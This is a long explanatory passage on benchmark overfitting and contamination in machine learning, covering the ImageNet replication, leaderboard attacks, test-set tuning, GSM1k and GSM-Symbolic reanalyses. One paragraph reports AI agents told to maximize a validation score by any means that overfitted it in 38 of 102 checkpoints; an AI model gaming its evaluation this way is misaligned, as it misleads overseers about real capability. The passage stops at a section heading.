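Three of the models fall from 90% to 84% on the public benchmark, for three different reasons. The fourth model's score does not change, although it is 6 points too high. Rewording the public items is therefore not enough to show whether a model has overfitted. Fresh items help, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones.

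### Three gaps between an old test set and a new one

Image classifiers are programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers had been tuning them on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. Their paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divides the difference between the old and new scores into three parts.

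Write a_S for a model's accuracy on the original test set and a_S′ for its accuracy on the new one. Each set is a sample from a larger population of possible images, and a_P and a_P′ are the accuracies the model would have on those two populations. Then

a_S − a_S′ = (a_S − a_P) + (a_P − a_P′) + (a_P′ − a_S′).

Recht and colleagues write this with error rates, which reverses the signs. The terms are as follows:

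- Adaptivity gap, a_S − a_P: how much better the model does on the original test set than on the population behind it. The gap grows when developers tune or choose models by their results on that set. Training directly on the test items is the extreme case.
- Distribution gap, a_P − a_P′: the effect of any systematic difference between the two populations, such as harder images in the new one.
- Generalization gap, a_P′ − a_S′: the luck of the draw in the new test set. The model was finished before these images were chosen, so only random sampling error contributes.

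Suppose a model scores 90% on the old set and 85% on the new one, and would score 88% on the old population and 85.5% on the new population. The 5-point drop is the sum of three gaps, with 2 points between the old set and the old population, 2.5 points between the two populations, and 0.5 points between the new population and the new set.

Testers see only the 90% and the 85%. They can shrink the generalization gap by collecting more new items, but the sum of the other two gaps remains. With only one model, they can't tell how much each of those gaps contributes, because either years of tuning or harder images alone could explain the whole drop.

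Later models have usually had more tuning on the same test set than earlier ones. If that tuning explained their higher scores, much of their lead would disappear on new images.

#### The new image sets

Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two image-classification benchmarks, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. A test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of at most about 1 point, so chance cannot explain drops of this size.

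The ranking hardly changed. The leading ImageNet model dropped to third, but its new score of 72.2% was level with the new leader's to one decimal place. AlexNet, a famous early model, was 64th on both sets. The new scores also closely followed a straight line. In percentages,

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2.

Because both slopes are above 1, a lead of one point on the old images became a lead of more than one point on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues would have expected leads to shrink if the later models had mainly overfitted the old test set, so they looked for the cause in the images.

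The researchers asked at least ten online workers to judge whether each candidate image belonged to its category. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how many workers had to select an image. They also personally checked the images and removed those with wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
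|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 |

Changing only the selection rule moved accuracy by about 14 points, and Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was the most likely cause of the drop. The table shows that small differences in how people choose images can have an effect that large, but it doesn't show which difference caused the drop. The version with the largest loss was also closest to the original set, whose images 71% of the workers selected on average.

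A simple model in the same study shows how harder images could produce slopes above 1. Each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty has mean μ and variance σ², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model falls by the same distance on the Φ⁻¹ scale. That distance corresponds to fewer points of accuracy near 100% than lower down. The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern well, since the falls from 98.4% to 95.5% and from 85.6% to 73.1% are both about 0.45 on this scale. The better models may therefore have lost fewer points simply because they started closer to 100%.

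The preserved ranking does not rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by about the same amount, because all the models would lose that amount on new images and stay in the same order. To detect this, testers would need images that the original creators had set aside at random and kept hidden. The experiment also predates language models trained on much of the web, so it provides little evidence about contamination, which researchers have since examined with new test sets such as GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K.

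### A comparison of four scores

Testers can use some arithmetic on the four scores in the earlier table to separate fragility from overfitting. This is a way to organize the evidence rather than an established test, and it depends on assumptions that they need to check.

Let A and B be the clean and perturbed scores on the public benchmark, and C and D the clean and perturbed scores on a fresh test set. Suppose that the model's accuracy on fresh items is q and that the change to the input costs it f points. On the public items, the model also has an advantage of w points that depends on the exact wording and v points that survive rewording. Then

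A = q + w + v

B = q − f + v

C = q

D = q − f.

Subtracting these from one another gives each part separately. For the model in the last row of the table, with scores of 90, 84, 85 and 82, the results are:

| Quantity | Formula | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility, f | C − D | 3 |
| Advantage tied to the wording, w | (A − B) − (C − D) | 3 |
| Advantage that survives rewording, v | B − D | 2 |
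| Total overfitting, w + v | A − C | 5 |

Rewording the public benchmark lowers the model's score by 6 points, 3 because of fragility and 3 because of overfitting. Overfitting still inflates the score on the reworded benchmark by 2 points.

Many tests compare scores only on the original tasks and on changed versions of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks before and after changing their requirements or starting code and updating the solutions to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which the paper presents as a sign of possible overfitting. Without similar changes to fresh tasks, it is hard to rule out that the edits made the tasks harder for any model.

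*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found an advantage that survives rewording. Singh invented programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could only know from training. Singh then trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Knowing the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points with the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase. Almost all of the advantage was therefore of the B − D kind, and comparing A with B would have missed it. The advantage from memorizing an ordinary question might survive paraphrasing less well, because paraphrasing these tasks left the arbitrary fact just as useful.

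#### When the arithmetic goes wrong

Four scores always produce values for the four unknowns, even if the assumptions are false.

The fresh items need to be as difficult as the public ones. If they are 2 points harder for every model, C and D both fall by 2. The estimates of fragility and the wording advantage stay the same because the error cancels, but B − D and A − C each become 2 points too large. In the example, this would account for all of the advantage that seemed to survive rewording. The ImageNet replication shows how hard it is to match difficulty, even when testers follow the original procedure closely.

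Dekoninck and colleagues correct for difficulty by running a set of reference models on both benchmarks. They fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the comparison benchmark, then measure how far a particular model's score lies above the curve. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the comparison benchmark should score 37% on the original. It scores 72%, so they estimate an inflation of 35 percentage points.

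If the comparison benchmark is a rewording of the original, the reference models show how much the rewording lowers other models' scores, as fresh items do in the four-score comparison. A model that is more fragile than the reference models could therefore look contaminated. The correction also gives only relative results, so if every reference model has seen the benchmark too, the curve will hide some of the inflation.

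The input change also needs to have the same effect on both sets. Testers should apply the same rewording method to each, but different starting scores can still make the drops hard to compare. On the probit (Φ⁻¹) scale, the drop from 85% to 82% is as large as one from 90% to about 87.7%. If that scale gives the fairer comparison, fragility accounts for only 2.3 points of the drop on the public items, and the wording advantage is 3.7 points.

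If the fresh items copy the public benchmark's format, a model that has learned habits specific to that format will score higher on both sets. Changing the format then removes the advantage from both, and the loss appears in the calculation as fragility. To separate overfitting from fragility, testers would need fresh items in several formats.

The 3-point wording advantage combines four scores, so its sampling error is also large. With 1,000 items in each set and no pairing of results, its standard error is about 2.2 points. Comparing each item with its own rewording reduces this error. That pairing doesn't help with B − D, because B and D are scores on different items. The standard error of B − D is about 1.7 points in the example, nearly as large as the 2-point estimate.

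One can check the comparison by running it on a model whose training ended before the public benchmark appeared. The model's two advantages should be close to zero. If they are not, the test sets probably either differ in difficulty or are affected differently by the change.

### How much repeated testing inflates scores

Three studies from 2026 examine adaptive overfitting directly. One builds a deliberate attack and the other two mostly imitate ordinary research, so the three disagree less than their main results suggest.

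#### A deliberate attack on a leaderboard

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, used stored results from four collections of language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They split the questions into a reused part, on which the attacker received feedback, and a held-out part.

The attack starts with two existing models that make different mistakes. The attacker submits thousands of random routers, which are rules that send each question to one model or the other. Some score well because they happen to send more of the reused questions to the model that answers them correctly. The attacker keeps these routers and combines their choices by vote. The vote accumulates their lucky choices on the reused questions, but the choices on held-out questions are still random.

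Allouah and Duchi tested two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard publishes an overall score only when it sets a new record. With Pareto feedback, it publishes a submission's score for each task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. False winners occurred, on average, in 48.5% of trials with scalar feedback and 95.2% with Pareto feedback. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

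The averages combine very different rates. On HELM Lite, the rate was 0.8% with scalar feedback and 99.2% with Pareto feedback. The attacker made as many as 32,768 submissions, far more than the 27 private versions reported for Chatbot Arena.

Detailed feedback helps the attacker because users can weight the tasks differently, and each weighting produces its own ranking. A submission that sets no overall record can still rank first for someone who cares mostly about coding, so the leaderboard reveals more about its test questions. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the test set size needed for k submissions grows in proportion to log k when the number of tasks is fixed, but in proportion to √k once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

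These results show what an attacker could do with published scores. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

#### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured a more ordinary practice, in which some developers compare hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Developers are supposed to compare them on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score.

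Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks, two for image-like data and three for language. For each benchmark, they tested eight model designs and repeated the experiment 30 times per design, with 30 random settings each time. In each repetition, they picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The difference between the two models' test scores is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

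| Benchmark | Average inflation across designs (points) | Designs out of 8 that moved up when only they used the test set | Designs out of 8 that moved up when all used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7–1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.3–2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 1.0–1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.2–0.9 | 4 | 1 |

In 35 of the 40 cases, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. This comparison understates the problem, because random variation can raise or lower a score and shrinks when researchers average more runs, while inflation always raises the score.

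The ranking depended on whether every design was tuned the same way. When all eight were tuned on the test set, the order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places on each of the others. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one other design in 18 of the 40 cases. A leaderboard may therefore be more misleading if one company tests many private versions than if every company does.

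The results of Fregonara and colleagues also bear on the kind of overfitting that Recht and colleagues could not rule out. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores on a benchmark by similar amounts, which would leave a ranking intact. But on CIFAR-10 it raised them by at most 0.2 points, while scores fell by 3 to 15 points on the new images. Many years of tuning could raise scores more than trying 30 random settings did, but it would have to raise them far more to explain most of the drop. Fregonara and colleagues did not test what happens when developers use each result to choose the next setting, and their largest model had only 142 million parameters.

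#### Why reuse often does little harm

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful training methods are usually easy to describe. A short description can name only a limited number of methods, which leaves few opportunities to find one that fits the test set by luck. If there are M possible descriptions and n test items, then with probability at least 1 − δ every described model's test accuracy is within

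√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of its true accuracy. The list of possible descriptions has to be fixed before anyone sees the test results.

The margin grows slowly with M because M appears inside a logarithm. In one example, a developer submits up to 50 models to a test of 5,000 items and learns only whether each one beats the previous best. The margin is 2.4 points for the first model. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback, but the margin is only 4.7 points.

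To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues had an AI agent based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, using scores on a validation set as feedback. A second agent summarized the method in at most 32 tokens. A third, which saw only the summary and the training data, then tried to reproduce the result. It came within 5% of the first agent's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each model had improved did as well as agents that saw the full scores.

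The researchers also told agents to maximize the validation score by any means and gave them direct access to the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a summary of up to 128 tokens, but neither could six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result is therefore strong but imperfect evidence of overfitting.

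The 32-token summaries do not by themselves guarantee accurate scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the formula allows an error of almost 20 points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The better evidence is that only genuine gains, not overfitted ones, remained after the summary.

Bertran and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Roelofs and colleagues, which found little overfitting to the public leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Mania and colleagues (2019) argue that another reason reuse does little harm is that competing models often make similar predictions, so choosing among them offers fewer chances to exploit luck than their number suggests. Neither similarity nor brevity protects against Allouah and Duchi's attack, because its random routers differ widely and a vote among many of them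 is hard to describe briefly.

The compression argument assumes that information about the test items reaches the model only through the feedback or the summary. A language model that memorized the items during training already has that information, and a few words can be enough for it to reproduce them. Short descriptions can therefore help explain why repeated testing often does little harm, but they don't protect against contamination.

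## What new and regenerated questions show

To get questions that a model has not seen, testers can have people write new ones that resemble the old ones, or they can change the names and numbers in each old question. Researchers have done both with GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark.

In one GSM8K question, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the model has to find the number of balls, which is 14. Someone writing a matching question might invent a problem about a baker that takes the same number of steps to solve. A program could instead keep the toys and change the numbers to 300, 60, 70 and 80, which makes the answer 90.

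A newly written question removes any help the model gets from having seen the old one, including memory of how to solve it. The main risk is that the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones, so the comparison mixes overfitting with a distribution gap, as in the ImageNet replication. Changing only the numbers in a question keeps the wording and the steps the same, but the model has to do different arithmetic and can still apply a method it memorized.

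### GSM1k: 1,205 newly written questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 questions that the data company Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new question with that number of steps. Writers were not allowed to paraphrase the examples or use a chatbot. The project paid its writers and checkers about $180,000.

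A second person then solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new questions tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team kept the 1,205 that best matched the original range.

They checked the match in three ways:

- Telling the sets apart. Nineteen people looked at groups of five questions, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts, which is within chance of the 20% expected from guessing.
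- Solving speed. Fourteen people solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Older models. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The last two checks could miss a modest difference in difficulty. The speed test covers only about 60 solved questions per set, and the largest GPT-2 model answered fewer than 1% of either set correctly. The stronger models provide better evidence. If GSM1k were harder in general, they should have lost points too, but Claude 3 Sonnet, which was far from a perfect score, rose from 71.9% to 73.5%.

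The table shows results for some of the 63 models. The prompt in the main test included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. A second test used worked examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with the second prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
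| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The frontier models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Even the models with large drops could solve many unfamiliar problems. Phi-2 still answered half of GSM1k correctly, close to the 54% scored by Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

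The results for single models are less secure than those for families. With the main prompt, 17 models had drops that were significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, and with the second prompt 12 did. Only five models had significant drops with both. Some models, such as Phi-2, narrowly missed the threshold with the second prompt, but for others the gap nearly disappeared. Worked examples from GSM8K may help a model more on GSM8K than on GSM1k, in which case part of the gap would be due to format. The answer format also caused problems for scoring, and DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the main prompt and 76.0% with the second.

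#### Did the models memorize the questions?

Zhang, Da and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by measuring how readily each model would generate GSM8K's test questions. For a question with c characters and tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they computed

(1/c) Σ log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}),

the log-probability the model gives each token after the ones before it, added up and divided by the length in characters. A higher value means that the text is more predictable to the model, as it would be if the model had trained on it.

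Models with higher values tended to have larger drops. The paper's abstract reports r² = 0.36 for this link, but its analysis section reports 0.36 as the rank correlation itself (p = 0.03). The second version fits better with the paper's Kendall's tau of 0.29. If it is right, the squared correlation is only 0.13, which is fairly weak.

Several models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest value and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their drops were similar (2.0 and 2.6 points). The Llemma models had high values and almost no drop, and their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Math-Shepherd had a fairly low value and one of the largest drops. It was trained with feedback on each step of its solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's chains of reasoning without showing it the test questions. Adaptive overfitting, or training data that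 resembles the benchmark without containing it, could also produce a drop.

The frontier models' gaps may be small because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough that having seen the test questions makes little difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one model.

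#### The release of GSM1k

The team kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. It appears to have done so, since Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face contains a public test set of questions and answers. Models trained since the release may have seen them.

The team also planned to keep testing new models, but Scale AI labels its GSM1k leaderboard, *Math*, "deprecated" as of January 2025. The published comparison covers only models tested up to July 2024. Repeating it would probably reveal little about the best current systems, because GPT-4o already scored 93% on the benchmark, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

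### GSM-Symbolic: the same questions with new names and numbers

In the paper that introduced GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues also regenerated 100 GSM8K test questions without adding any clauses. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, a range for each number, and conditions that keep the answer a whole number. A program filled each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test, or 5,000 new questions. The researchers reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

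| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | Average of 50 new versions (%) | Standard deviation between versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |

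The paper describes the decline as affecting every model, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B did slightly better on the new questions. Scores also varied between versions, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. When the researchers changed only the names, scores stayed close to the original. Changing the numbers lowered scores more and made them more variable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results, and those from GSM-NoOp, as evidence of pattern matching rather than formal reasoning. They argued that changing the names in a problem should not affect a student who understands it. They also suggested that some of the original questions may have been in the training data.

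GSM-Symbolic also tests longer versions of the questions. For example, a question about the cost of a phone call gained a third price band, then a discount on large bills. Adding one clause lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 68.1%, and adding two lowered it to 41.8%. The longer questions require more work, so lower scores alone don't show that a model is matching patterns. o1-preview scored 95.4% with one added clause and 94.0% with two, both slightly higher than its score without them.

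### Objections to the GSM-Symbolic result

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalyzed the published scores. They first argue that the variation between versions is unsurprising. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21/100), or 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0. The variation expected from chance is probably less than 4.1 points, because a model nearly always finds some templates easy and others hard, so its results on those templates vary less.

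Their second objection is that the drop itself may be due to chance, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B's original 87% has a 95% interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its new average of 79.1%. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They then pooled results within two groups of seven models, chosen to be less closely related than the full list. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 for the larger models and 0.078 for the smaller ones, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

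Two of the four significant results are doubtful for another reason. The original paper lists a score of 25.6% on the new questions for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. It also lists 74.6% for both versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. This looks like a copying error, and it accounts for one of the significant drops and the only significant gain. The other two significant drops were for Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

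#### Larger numbers in the new questions

The new questions may also require harder arithmetic. In the toy template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. The original question has 62 toys and 14 balls, so the template cannot generate it.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three calculations in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter but not how much they matter across the benchmark.

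Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this problem and found that most final answers had fewer than five digits, a range in which the models they tested rarely made mistakes. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a question with four calculations, where any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's accuracy fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only a small part of the drop.

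#### The authors' reply

In an appendix added later, Mirzadeh and colleagues report a different test, in which they treat the original score as a fixed number and check whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from it. The difference was significant for nearly every model. They accept that the results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

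One argument counts any variation in a model's results across renamed versions of a question against the model. It assumes that someone who truly understands a question should get every version right and someone who doesn't should get every version wrong, so an ideal reasoner's results would not vary by chance. This supports the narrow claim that the models are not ideal reasoners. It is less helpful for deciding whether their GSM8K scores are inflated, because careless slips would also produce variation.

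A simple compromise is to treat the original test as one more version drawn from the same templates. Gemma 2 9B's original score is 7.9 points, or 2.6 standard deviations, above its average on the new versions. That would be unusual for a random version, so by this standard the drop is real. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is not so unusual, so its drop is uncertain.

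### A model that compares each question with its own variants

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them a result for every question. They analyzed these results with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data in which some observations are grouped. Here, each group is an original question and its 50 variants, which share a template.

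For each language model, the method describes the chance p of a correct answer as

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + u_t + b·v.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, a is the model's general level, and u_t is an adjustment for template t, positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. Since v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, b is the effect of changing the names and numbers after allowing for the template's difficulty. "Mixed" refers to combining one effect that is the same for all templates (b) with others that vary at random from template to template (u_t).

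Suppose that b halves the odds of a correct answer. If the model solves a template 80% of the time, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and its success rate falls to 67%. If it solves a template 98% of the time, its success rate falls only to 96%. The same value of b can therefore describe large losses on hard templates and small losses on easy ones.

To estimate the uncertainty in b, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. If b is negative in nearly all the fits, the drop does not depend on a few unusual templates.

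The effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models, including Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, the two models with undisputed drops in the earlier reanalysis. An earlier analysis, which fitted the formula only once per model, had flagged 10 models.

Eight of the 20 models had statistically significant drops. Only one false alarm would be expected from 20 tests at the 5% level, although the tests are not independent because they all share the same templates. The other 12 models may have smaller drops that the test could not detect, since each template has only one original question. The study therefore undermines the claim that all models decline, but it does not show that most models were unaffected.

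#### Separating the numbers from the rewording

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. To measure the load this places on a model, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a question. The sum is 5.1 for the original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 8.0 with 60, 70, 80 and 300. They added this sum to the formula as another possible cause of errors.

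Once the larger numbers were taken into account, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers were significantly associated with more errors in three of these four models, but not in the fourth. The loss of significance does not prove that larger numbers caused the whole drop. Because variants tend to have larger numbers, the two effects are hard to separate, and the estimate of each is less certain.

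A second experiment, which gives more direct evidence, rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways. Two versions used ordinary language, one of them with headings for the given quantities and the goal. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic.

- Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the variants with both ordinary-language prompts, but not when it wrote programs. This suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty.
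- Gemma 2B no longer did significantly worse when the prompt made it list the quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, did significantly worse only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. The researchers suspect learned patterns in these two cases.
- Llama 3 8B gave many empty answers with the new ordinary-language prompts, so its results may reflect trouble with the format.

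These explanations are tentative. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of the four new prompts. That could mean the models had learned solutions tied to the usual GSM8K format, or that they were sensitive to prompts in general. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

### Numeric remapping in 2026

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried the same idea on newer models and kept the numbers small. Their software replaces handmade templates with a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, which works in stages:

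1. It writes the solution as a formula. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72.
2. It proposes new values that suit the story, such as 30 friends and "a fifth as many".
3. A program puts the values into the formula to get the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The model lists the phrases to replace, and a program replaces them and leaves everything else unchanged.

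Automatic checks then remove questions whose text and formula no longer match. The researchers began with the GSM8K questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and 732 of 1,885 remained. They did the same with MAWPS and MultiArith, two benchmarks with shorter and simpler problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, new numbers (%) | Reported drop (points) | MAWPS, original (%) | MAWPS, new numbers (%) |
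|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 19.4 | 88.4 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 94.5 | 98.3 |

Barker and colleagues measure the reported drops from 100%. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, the only one of the three models that had answered every selected question correctly. The drops of 19.4 and 25.8 points for the other two models may therefore include questions they also got wrong with the original numbers.

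The original scores cover all the questions and the new ones only a selection, so subtracting one from the other doesn't solve the problem. On MAWPS, all three models scored higher with the new numbers, probably because the selection had removed hard questions. A fair comparison would use each model's score on the original versions of the same 732 questions.

Even GPT-OSS's drop is partly an effect of selection. Some of its original correct answers were probably lucky, and it would miss a few of those questions if it tried them again unchanged. This loss would be largest, about 6 points, if it had a 94% chance of answering each question correctly. If the 732 questions are typical, at least 6 of the 12 points therefore come from the new numbers, any faulty questions that passed the automatic checks, and answers that the scorer misread. Barker and colleagues warn that reasoning models' long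 outputs can be cut off or hard to score.

The study also has limited bearing on whether benchmark scores are inflated. It used 2,000 GSM8K questions, but the test set has only 1,319, so at least 681 must come from the training set, which GSM8K's creators published for developers to train on. A higher score on those questions than on new versions does not show that a model was trained on the test set.

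### Memory, arithmetic or both

Changing a number in a question usually tests memory and arithmetic together, and the wrong answers can help distinguish the two. Suppose a model solved the original toy question and is then given the version with 300 toys, whose answer is 90. If it answers 14, it has probably recalled the old answer. If it writes 300 − 60 − 70 − 80 = 100, it has used the right method but made an arithmetic error. If it adds all four numbers and answers 510, it has misunderstood the question, and its earlier success may have come from memory.

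Testers can also separate the causes in advance by making several versions of each question:

| Version | Most likely causes of a drop |
|---|---|
| New names, same numbers | Memory of the exact wording, or sensitivity to names |
| New numbers of similar size | Memory of the answer or of the original calculations |
| Larger numbers | The same, plus harder arithmetic |
| Larger numbers, with a program doing the calculation | Memory, or trouble turning the story into a formula |

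Some results will change by chance, so each version needs a repeat run of the original questions for comparison. Questions can also differ in difficulty even when their numbers are similar in size. For example, 40 + 50 is easier than 47 + 58.

These versions cannot be used to detect whether a model has memorized the method. A model that learned from the original question to subtract three quantities from a total will pass all four tests but could still fail an unfamiliar problem of the same difficulty. Detecting this overfitting requires newly written questions like those in GSM1k, which are hard to match in difficulty to the originals.

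## Whether a drop after rewording proves overfitting

Writing a matched test set such as GSM1k takes a lot of work and money. Rewording an existing benchmark is much cheaper, and some researchers treat a lower score on the reworded version as evidence of overfitting. Their argument has four steps:

1. The rewording preserves the meaning and difficulty of the questions.
2. The drop in the score is larger than chance would produce.
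3. A model that had not overfitted would show no drop.
4. The model has therefore overfitted to the benchmark.

A drop in score after rewording proves overfitting if three premises are true: the rewording kept the meaning of the questions, the drop is not due to chance, and only overfitted models lose points when questions are reworded. Testers can check the first two with ordinary methods, but the third is much harder to support.

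### C-BOD, a test for overfitting

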